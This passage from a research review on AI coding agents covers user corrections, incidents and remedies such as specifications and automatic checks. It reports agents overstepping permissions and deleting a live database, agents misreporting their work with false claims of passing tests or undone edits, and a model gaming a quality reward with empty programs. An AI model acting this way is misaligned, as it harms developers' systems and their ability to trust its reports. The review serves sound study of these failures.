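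Another measure is how much of the agents' code people kept. Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of it ended up in a commit. Agents overwrote some of the rest, but users deleted or left out most of it. Users may discard code because it missed their intent, or because they asked for a quick experiment and learned what they needed from it.

Users seldom spell out security requirements. A scanning tool found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in commits where an agent had written nearly everything, compared with 0.12 where people had written all the code. The two sets of commits came from different projects and tasks, so the agents may not account for the whole difference.

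### What users correct

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separated misunderstandings from other complaints in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. Of these sessions, 5,785 came from an earlier release of SWE-chat, so the two studies are not independent. GPT-5.4 read each session and listed the episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to something the agent did. In a second pass, it discarded almost half of these episodes because the conversation did not support them. That left 16,118 episodes, and two experts judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

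An episode can belong to more than one of these categories:

| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.6% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% |
| Ran a malformed command or used a tool wrongly | 2.9% |

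This works out to about one misread intent for every five sessions and three broken constraints for every ten. The episodes aren't spread evenly, so the share of sessions with such a problem must be lower than these rates.

In one misread request, the developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages with buttons to move between them, but the agent built a page that kept loading more items as the user scrolled. Both are common ways to present a long list, and the developer hadn't specified which one they wanted. Gaps in the request contributed to 44.1% of the episodes where an agent misread the intent. In a case from the largest category, a developer asked for a minimal change to let one database column hold empty values, and the agent expanded it into a full migration procedure.

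Tang and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 label the causes. It attributed 36.5% of the episodes to a failure to follow a clear instruction, 15.4% to a vague or incomplete one, 4.3% to lost context and 2.4% to the agent's defaults overriding an instruction. For 26.9%, it couldn't determine the cause.

These figures may understate how much vague requests matter relative to ignored instructions, because the study counts only what users complained about in the chat. A user is likely to object when the agent breaks an explicit rule, but may correct a small misreading without comment. The cause labels are also among the least reliable parts of the data. The two experts agreed on only 65% of them, and the model matched their final answers 72% of the time. "Failure to follow an instruction" is also a leftover category that doesn't explain why the agent failed. Compaction could have caused some of these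 failures, but a log may not show whether the instruction was still in the context window.

The overall rate of such episodes fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but broken constraints made up a growing share of those that remained, both in code editors and on the command line. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code more than obedience to the developer's rules, which agrees with the explanation based on test rewards. The growing share doesn't mean that agents broke more rules, since faulty code may have declined faster than broken constraints did.

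Most of the episodes wasted the developer's time and reduced their trust, but did no other harm. In 8.5%, the agent damaged the code or another system, and the damage was nearly always easy to reverse. Agents corrected themselves without a complaint from the developer in only 3.0% of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution.

### Simulated sessions based on real work

Logs rarely contain a full account of what the user wanted, so some researchers recreate everyday work with simulated users whose goals they control. For *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) created 16 scenarios, some from interviews with programmers about tasks they had done that day or the day before, and others from summaries of real use. A language model plays the user in each scenario twice, first as relaxed and then as mildly rude, for 32 sessions per agent. Other language models then review the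 complete sessions, alongside automatic checks such as tests.

The reviews describe problems that a pass-or-fail result would not show. The judges considered Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's result fit for purpose in 11 of the 32 sessions. Seven reviews noted missing documentation or database work that the task required. Seven found unreliable reports from the agent, including claims that all tests had passed when the record showed failed checks.

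Across 15 systems, scores for following instructions correlated at 0.89 with the judges' ratings of the end result, but at only 0.56 with the automatic checks. This fits the other evidence that tests capture only part of what users ask for. But the same kind of judge produced both the instruction scores and the ratings, so a good general impression could have raised both. Podivilov and colleagues compared the judges with people only in small, informal trials. The sessions are also closer to an experiment than to a record of use, since no real person was waiting for the result.

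### Surveys of reviewers and developers

People who work with agents can report problems that logs don't record, such as doubts about whether a patch belongs in the project. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking each of them matched questions about pull requests written by people and by AI.

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
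|---|---|---|
| Would block approval if some uncertainty remained | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Working through the critical cases oneself is enough evidence to approve | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would pause a review because ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Almost two-thirds of respondents (64.9%) had less initial trust in AI-written pull requests, and 61.1% wanted more evidence before approving one. They also relied less on test coverage. In written answers, they said plausible code is hard to check without reliable knowledge of the project. The second row of the table supports this. Reviewers who can't rely on the author's understanding have to work through the important cases themselves.

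*Who Pays the Review Cost?*, which evidently draws on the same survey, also reports what would make reviewers more willing to spend time on an AI-written change: a limited scope, reasons that refer to the project, checks beyond the automatic ones, and a person who answers questions and takes responsibility for the code after the merge. Most of these conditions concern whether someone understands why the change belongs in the project, which is close to what Naur meant by having the project's theory.

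Reviewers may not act as they say they do. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a change labelled as written by a person or by AI. The label had no detectable effect, but developers accepted more of the incorrect changes when the code was more complex. Awan's finding that reviews have become more permissive is also hard to reconcile with the strict standards reported in the survey.

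Other surveys cover what goes wrong after the code is in use. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 31.4% of 137 practitioners reported excessive unused code, and 42.3% reported unnecessary dependencies (outside packages). Interviewees also mentioned changes nobody had requested.

One respondent used AI to write the basic version of a six-stage approval system. The system worked, but changing a single value meant editing six places. The second version of the theatre's `unique_emails` had the same fault, because it had its own copy of a shared rule. Another respondent's team spent two days debugging an AI-generated module with unusual logic, then gave up and rewrote it.

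The percentages count people who have had a problem at least once, so they can be high even if the problem is rare. There is no comparable figure for code written by people, and Goel and colleagues found that developers' patches also contain unneeded code. Surveys of current users also leave out anyone who tried an agent and stopped. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), for example, half of the 203 respondents used agents every day.

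### Incidents reported by users

Some users file complaints after an agent damages their work. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, searched 16,586 reports on the public issue trackers of 13 AI coding tools and models. They confirmed 547 safety failures during ordinary work and rated 326 (60%) as high or critical severity. The main types included broken constraints, destructive operations, actions without permission, and deception. Over 65% of the incidents happened while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring software.

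People report disasters more readily than small annoyances, so the 60% is a poor guide to how severe a typical failure is. The number of tasks that went well is also unknown, so there is no way to estimate how often such incidents happen. Most reports give only the user's side. They can still establish that a kind of failure occurs, and their details sometimes show which requirement the agent missed.

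In September 2025, a developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live service on Cloudflare Workers, a platform that runs programs on Cloudflare's servers. The instruction was "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." According to the developer, the agent edited an existing configuration file, and the system then failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent said it had undone the edit, but the changes were still there.

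The instruction was meant to protect a working system, so the developer's intent was clear enough, even if a very literal reader might argue that a configuration file isn't code. That argument also wouldn't excuse the false report that followed.

The same agent also added a library for Amazon's storage service without checking whether it would run on Cloudflare's platform. The developer's service crashed, and they had to restore an earlier version. No instruction had mentioned compatibility, but the agent had information about where the program would run and could have checked. The developer wrote that spending several hours on the repairs had destroyed their trust in the tool.

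Al Hasan and Biswas also cite a widely reported case involving Replit, an online programming service. Its agent ran commands without permission and deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system.

In another incident, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a development dataset. The agent broke no explicit instruction, but it chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month and duplicated services that already existed. It did not check how much data there was or what the options cost, and it gave no warning. Everything appeared to work, so the developer noticed only six months later, when a $2,400 bill arrived for a system that should have cost about $30.

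## Trials of specifications, automatic checks and training

The developer who received the $2,400 bill had never given the agent a cost limit for the database. One remedy is to write down such requirements and agree on them before the agent starts. Other remedies are to turn written rules into automatic checks, give the agent records of past work, or change what is rewarded in training.

### Writing the specification first

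In specification-first development, the developer and the agent settle on a written description of the required behaviour before the agent writes any code. Often the agent drafts the description and the developer corrects it. For the theatre's mailing list, a draft might look like this:

```text
unique_emails(emails)
1. Return one address for each person.
2. Two addresses belong to the same person if normalize_email
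   gives the same result for both.
3. Keep the spelling the person used first.
4. Return the addresses in alphabetical order.
```

The manager can spot the mistake in point 4 without knowing any Python, and can change it to sign-up order while the fix still only takes changing one line. The review doesn't help with a requirement that neither side thinks of, and the agent still has to follow the finished specification.

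Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, tested whether the form of a specification matters. Agents had to build a task-management server with 25 routes and five services. The services could communicate only through a shared event bus, where one service announces an event and others react to it. Canedo described this design in prose, in diagrams with numbered rules, in the OpenAPI format for describing routes, in the C4 modelling language, and in TypeScript contracts, which declare every function the services must provide. For example, the prose version said that services should not call each other directly, while the contracts banned any service file from importing another.

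Each of six models built the server three times from every version, for 90 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rated the results from 1 to 10.

| Model | Prose | Best other format | Spread across all five formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.42 | 8.50 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 | 7.33 | 7.50 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.08 | 6.92 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.75 | 6.83 | 1.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.58 | 7.25 | 1.67 |
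| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.83 | 6.92 | 2.42 |

Canedo concludes that format hardly matters for strong models and that structured formats help weaker ones. Three runs per format are too few to be confident of this. Scores varied so much between runs with the same format that chance alone would typically produce a spread between formats of about 1.0 points for Sonnet and 1.2 for Haiku. The better evidence that structure helps weaker models is that prose came last for three of the four and second to last for the other.

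Canedo puts most weight on a different result, that Gemini 2.5 Flash implemented 33% of the routes from prose and 100% from TypeScript contracts. It scored 33%, 33% and 67% with the other formats. These scores would arise if the checking program recognised either all the routes or none of them in each run. In that case, the improvement is from one successful run in three to three in three, which could easily be luck.

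Including a description of the architecture made a larger difference than the format of that description. In three extra runs, Sonnet received the same features and routes but no architecture. It again implemented every route, but its average score was 5.08, and none of the three servers had an event bus. The judge looked for one, but Sonnet's instructions did not mention it, so the low score reflects missing information rather than poor design.

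### Specifications that run

An executable specification is a program that tests whether code meets a description. A common form is a condition attached to a function. In *CodeSpecBench* (2026), the test software runs such conditions inside real projects. A precondition examines the inputs just before the function runs, and a postcondition examines the inputs, the result and any changed data just afterwards. Here is a postcondition for the theatre's function:

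```python
def check_unique_emails(emails, result):
    people = [normalize_email(e) for e in result]
    assert len(people) == len(set(people))    # nobody appears twice
    positions = [emails.index(e) for e in result]
    assert positions == sorted(positions)     # sign-up order is kept
```

Unlike the project's original test, this check would catch the function that sorts addresses alphabetically when run on a list that isn't in alphabetical order. But a function that always returned an empty list would pass, because nothing in the check requires everyone who signed up to appear.

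*CodeSpec* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had an agent write its own checks. The agent splits a feature request into smaller requirements. For each one, it searches the project for evidence of which functions should be involved and how they should connect. It then writes architecture checks, which test whether those functions exist and pass data to one another, and behaviour checks, which test outputs, unusual inputs and changes of state. As it writes the feature, it runs the checks and corrects the code until they pass or its budget runs out.

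In the best-known result, which Canedo cites, an average of 71.8% of tests passed with executable specifications, against 43.8% with the same plans kept as text. The *CodeSpec* paper confirms both numbers, but they cover only the tasks in a 30-task set that had instructions of 3,000 to 5,000 words, and they don't measure the share of tasks solved. On tasks with shorter instructions, the two versions did about equally well.

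The results on larger sets are more modest. All the agents in this table used DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Agent | Tests passed (30 tasks) | Tests passed (200 tasks) | Tasks solved (of 200) | Cost per task (of the 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 62.6% | 43.4% | 25 | $0.09 |
| RTADev, which plans in text | 65.3% | 46.1% | 26 | $0.15 |
| CodeSpec | 70.7% | 49.9% | 28 | $0.16 |

The checks raised the share of tests passed more clearly than the number of finished tasks. On a set of 100 tasks, Mini-SWE-Agent solved more than CodeSpec (24 against 17), although it passed a smaller share of the tests. The 24 may be a mistake, because Mini-SWE-Agent solved only 25 of the 200 tasks.

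Both kinds of check seem to help. On the 30 tasks, the agent passed 62.6% of the tests without any checks, 64.0% with architecture checks alone, 66.6% with behaviour checks alone and 70.7% with both. In one task, the agent had to add tracing to MLflow, a tool for managing machine-learning projects. With a textual plan, it identified the main components but left out an import and used the wrong condition to choose between two kinds of record, and it passed 56.7% of the tests. Wang and colleagues argue that a failed check points the agent to this sort of broken connection, whereas the agent can overlook a line in a long plan.

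However, nobody reviews these checks before the agent uses them. If the agent has misread the request, its checks will test for the wrong behavior. Weaker models also write poor checks. In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026), checks that the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B placed inside programs scored 0.28 for correctness and 0.17 for completeness. Extra training raised correctness to 0.44 and completeness to 0.78, so many checks were still wrong.

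### Why added constraints lowered scores elsewhere

In contrast to these gains, Dente and colleagues found losses in their study of "constraint decay", but most of those losses came from a harder task, especially from having to use a database. Canedo's server keeps everything in memory and uses no outside packages, so its architecture adds fewer opportunities for error.

The studies also differ in what they score and what they vary. Dente and colleagues' scores depend mostly on behaviour, so an agent gains little from a tidy design. Canedo's judge gives points for following the architecture, which an agent can do reliably only if it knows the architecture. Wang and colleagues kept the requirements the same and changed only whether the agent could test its code against its plan.

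The losses therefore reflect the difficulty of meeting more requirements, not any harm from writing them down. If a project needs a layered architecture, leaving it out of the specification makes the task look easier but produces code the project can't use.

### How ContextCov turns a rule into a check

Many projects already have written rules in their context files. ContextCov, Sharma's system, turns these into programs that watch what an agent does. One rule in Visual Studio Code's instruction file bans the command `npm run compile`, because the developers want agents to rely on a build process that is already running. The rule passes through five steps:

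1. ContextCov splits the file into separate instructions and records the headings above each one, here "Validating TypeScript changes". The headings matter because "Use pytest" under "Backend" should not apply to the whole project.
2. A language model rewrites the instruction so that it makes sense on its own: "Block npm run compile commands".
3. The model classifies it as a rule about commands. Other rules concern patterns in the code, the structure of the project, or design principles that require judgement.
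4. Claude Code writes a short Python function that recognises the banned command. ContextCov saves it in a file that developers can read, edit or switch off.
5. ContextCov places a small program, also named `npm`, where the system will find it before the real one. When the agent runs `npm run compile`, this program stops the command, names the broken rule and tells the agent to look at the output of the build task instead. It passes permitted commands on to the real `npm`.

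The check runs outside the model, so it still works if the agent overlooks the rule or if compaction removes the rule from the context window. But it blocks only a specific command, so an agent that started the TypeScript compiler in some other way would defeat the rule's aim without triggering the check. Sharma uses the example to explain the system and did not measure how agents respond to this rule.

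### Accuracy and effect of the checks

Sharma's main experiment used 300 tasks from 12 Python projects in SWE-bench. These projects had no context files, so a language model wrote them from the developers' documentation and settings. ContextCov produced 788 checks from 1,498 lines of instructions: 296 on commands, 241 on code patterns, 158 on project structure and 93 on design principles.

The checks reported 5,435 possible violations in the projects' existing code. People examined 384 of these and judged 82.8% to be real violations. That figure doesn't show how many violations the checks missed.

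GPT-5.2 attempted each task once with only the context file, once with a second model reviewing its patch against the file, and once with ContextCov. It could revise its work up to five times in the last two cases.

| Set-up | No violations, according to ContextCov | No problems, according to the model reviewer | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context file only | 67.0% | 29.2% | 53.0% |
| With model reviewer | 50.3% | 50.3% | 52.3% |
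| With ContextCov | 88.3% | 30.1% | 57.3% |

The rise from 67.0% to 88.3% shows that agents can correct many violations once a program flags them. But ContextCov's checks both guided the agent and graded its work. The model reviewer, which was more independent, found almost no difference between patches written with and without ContextCov. It isn't clear which grader's results are closer to how the projects' maintainers would judge the patches.

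The second row may contain an error, because the share of clean patches and the average number of problems per patch (1.01) are the same under both graders, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Sharma's conclusion that a model reviewer makes compliance worse is therefore doubtful.

The checks don't seem to have stopped the agent from solving tasks. It solved 172 of the 300 tasks with ContextCov and 159 without it (p = 0.031). Extra rounds of revision could explain some of the gain, although the agent with a model reviewer also had extra rounds and did not improve. Sharma made three such comparisons without adjusting for their number, so the evidence that checks help agents solve tasks is weak.

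### Rules that resist translation

Rules are easiest to translate into automatic checks when they name something visible, such as a command, a code pattern or a folder. Other rules depend on why the code exists. For example, Visual Studio Code's file prohibits using another component's storage keys just to make changes to that component, and requires a proper interface instead. A check would have to determine which component owns each key and why the new code uses it. ContextCov gives such rules to a language model, which issues a warning but doesn't block the change.

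Rules about the order of an agent's actions are also hard to check. The same file requires agents to look for compilation errors before they run any script. ContextCov's command checks receive the command, its arguments and the system settings, none of which shows whether the agent has read the compiler's output.

Other rules have no clear scope. "Use pnpm" could mean that agents should avoid `npm` in one folder or avoid every other package manager everywhere. Sharma chose the strict reading, reasoning that developers can correct a false alarm but may never notice a missed violation. A vague phrase such as "a clean architecture" is harder to check, because someone must decide what it means before a program can test it. Developers can at least read the generated check to see how the model interpreted their words.

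### Memory from past commits

A project's history contains some of what agents need. *Your Code Agent Can Grow Alongside You with Structured Memory* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents MemCoder, which supplies past commits to an agent. For each commit, a language model reads the message and the changed code, then writes down keywords, the problem, its root cause and the solution. When the agent gets a new task, it writes a search query, and MemCoder returns the most relevant entries. A second agent uses them to write tests and a checklist for the new code.

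MemCoder could retrieve only commits older than the issue it was working on. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it solved these shares of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified:

| What the agent had | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No project memory | 68.4% |
| Past commits in their original form | 73.0% |
| Past commits with the written analysis | 76.4% |
| Commits, analysis, and the second agent's tests and checklist | 77.8% |

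The original commits account for about half of the gain, and the analysis for most of the rest. The last step added only seven tasks, which could be due to chance. In a separate trial on 200 tasks with a single search, the benefit levelled off after about eight commits, and very large numbers made the agent worse.

These results suggest that a project's history contains knowledge agents can use. For Django's `distinct()` bug, a memory built from commits could have supplied the explanation in the rollback message if the search had found it. However, Deng and colleagues graded patches only by tests, so their results don't show whether memory leads agents to follow a project's conventions.

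MemCoder also doesn't use discussions between reviewers, where many of those conventions first appear. The closest trial is SWE-Shield, in which design rules drawn from past reviews reduced violations only slightly. MemCoder can add new solutions to its memory after a person approves them, but the experiments don't measure the effect.

### Rewards for smaller edits

Training could make a model follow such preferences without a reminder. Many coding models learn from tests alone, as in *Kimi-Dev* (2025). Zhu, Lim and Kan added a penalty for over-editing. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to repair planted bugs with this reward:

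reward = 0.1 − excess, if the repair passes the tests

reward = −0.2, if it fails

The excess, described earlier, compares the size of the model's edit with that of the smallest repair. A passing repair with an excess of 0.05 earns 0.05. One with an excess of 0.35 earns −0.25, which is less than a failing repair earns.

They compared this with three methods that learn from examples. The figures in the last three columns all come from new conditions, either types of bug that were not in the training data or LiveCodeBench, a general programming test.

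| Training method | Repairs that pass, familiar bugs | Repairs that pass, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | Change on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the smallest repairs | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Imitate the model's own smallest passing repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| Prefer its smallest passing repair to its largest | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
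| Reinforcement learning with the reward above | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

The model that imitated perfect repairs learned to undo the bugs it had practised on and did badly on others. Reinforcement learning produced small edits without this loss. With a reward for passing tests alone, the same model had an excess of 0.189 on new bugs and passed 73.5% of the time. Its bulky repairs shrank when the reward also included edit size, which supports part of the explanation based on test rewards.

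The smaller edits also carried over to real Java bugs. The trained model changed an average of 35.3 tokens per successful repair instead of 51.9, and its pass rate barely moved (7.0% against 7.4%). Because the pass rate is so low, the result is weak evidence about larger models working on whole projects. Reviewers do appear to prefer smaller edits, at least in short functions. Three experienced developers compared pairs of passing repairs, and in 94.8% of the clear cases the majority judged the one with less excess change easier to review.

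Other teams have designed the penalty differently:

- In *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026), the penalty applies only when enough of the model's attempts at a task are correct, so that it doesn't discourage a model that is still learning to fix the bug.
- The reward in *CROCODIL* (2026) compares the size of the edit with that of the developer's own change, so larger tasks allow larger edits.
- *BoostAPR* (2026) combines the share of tests passed with a penalty that grows with the size of the edit, up to a limit.
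- *AiXapply* (2026) concerns models that insert a finished change into a file. Its reward penalises damage outside the intended area more heavily than an incomplete edit.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) also describes training the model to change nothing when the developer's intent is missing or ambiguous. The training data include 2,347 examples of such cases.

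A penalty on size is only a rough substitute for a reviewer's judgement. Goel and colleagues suggest that training should target unneeded code within the fix, since debugging leftovers are a small part of the problem. But they also found that much of the code that the tests didn't need matched the behaviour of the developer's own patch, so a model trained to avoid such code could, like pruning, leave out something the user needed. User feedback, which the Qwen team includes in its rewards, comes closer to what people want, though it reflects only what those users noticed.

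### Retests at equal cost

Many remedies give the model extra attempts, so an improvement may come from the attempts rather than the remedy. *Beyond Passing Tests*, a systematic review of 628 studies published up to October 2026, includes new experiments that control for this with a baseline called best-of-n. The model writes n answers, a program discards those that fail the visible tests, and a set of code analysers picks the answer with the fewest problems.

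The review retested 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B, and 51 of them beat a single answer on the quality they were meant to improve. But only one beat best-of-n by more than the margin of error, and 22 did significantly worse than best-of-n. With 66 comparisons, one or two such wins would be likely by chance.

More detailed results for the same model show why some techniques look better than they are. All but the first row use up to four calls to the model:

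| Method | Analyser problems per 1,000 lines | Readability rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 26.5 | 3.74 |
| Instruction to write high-quality code | 24.7 | 4.03 |
| Best of four answers | 19.2 | 4.48 |
| Repeated feedback from the analysers | 10.2 | 3.94 |
| Training that rewards passing tests with no analyser problems | 12.9 | 4.51 |

Repeated feedback removed the most problems, but a separate model judge rated the code as less readable than the best of four ordinary answers. The same happened with all three other models in the main experiment. Training on the analysers' results also reduced problems and barely changed the rating. The small advantage of the instruction to write good code came from choosing among four answers. With a single answer, the instruction increased the number of problems on every model.

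The review also describes what happens when a reward measures only quality. In one earlier study, a model learned to write empty programs or comments, in which an analyser finds no faults. In another, human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed an automatic security check.

These experiments measured general qualities such as readability, speed and security, not whether code does what a user meant or follows a project's own rules. They can't show whether ContextCov or CodeSpec works. They are still a reason for caution, because ContextCov's clearest gain was also on its own checks, and CodeSpec cost twice as much as Mini-SWE-Agent on the 30-task set. Neither study included a baseline that chose the best of several ordinary attempts at the same cost. The success of best-of-n also suggests a use for project rules that these studies did not test. An agent could produce several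 patches, run the checks on each, and keep the one with the fewest violations.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

All of these remedies depend on someone having expressed the requirement. ContextCov can enforce a sentence in a context file, MemCoder can find a reason in a commit, and a reward can include anything a program or person has scored. None of them can supply a requirement that exists only in the user's head, such as the theatre manager's plan for free tickets. The agent has to ask about it, or the manager has to notice the mistake while reading the specification.

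Even a written requirement may be incomplete as a check. Canedo's automatic checker gave the three servers that had no event bus an average architecture score of 96.8%, because most of the score came from other features. In 11 of the 90 main runs, the checker found no violations, yet the model judge gave 5 or less out of 10 for following the rules. Some of those servers obeyed the ban on imports between services but sent requests from one service to another through the router, which defeated the ban's purpose.
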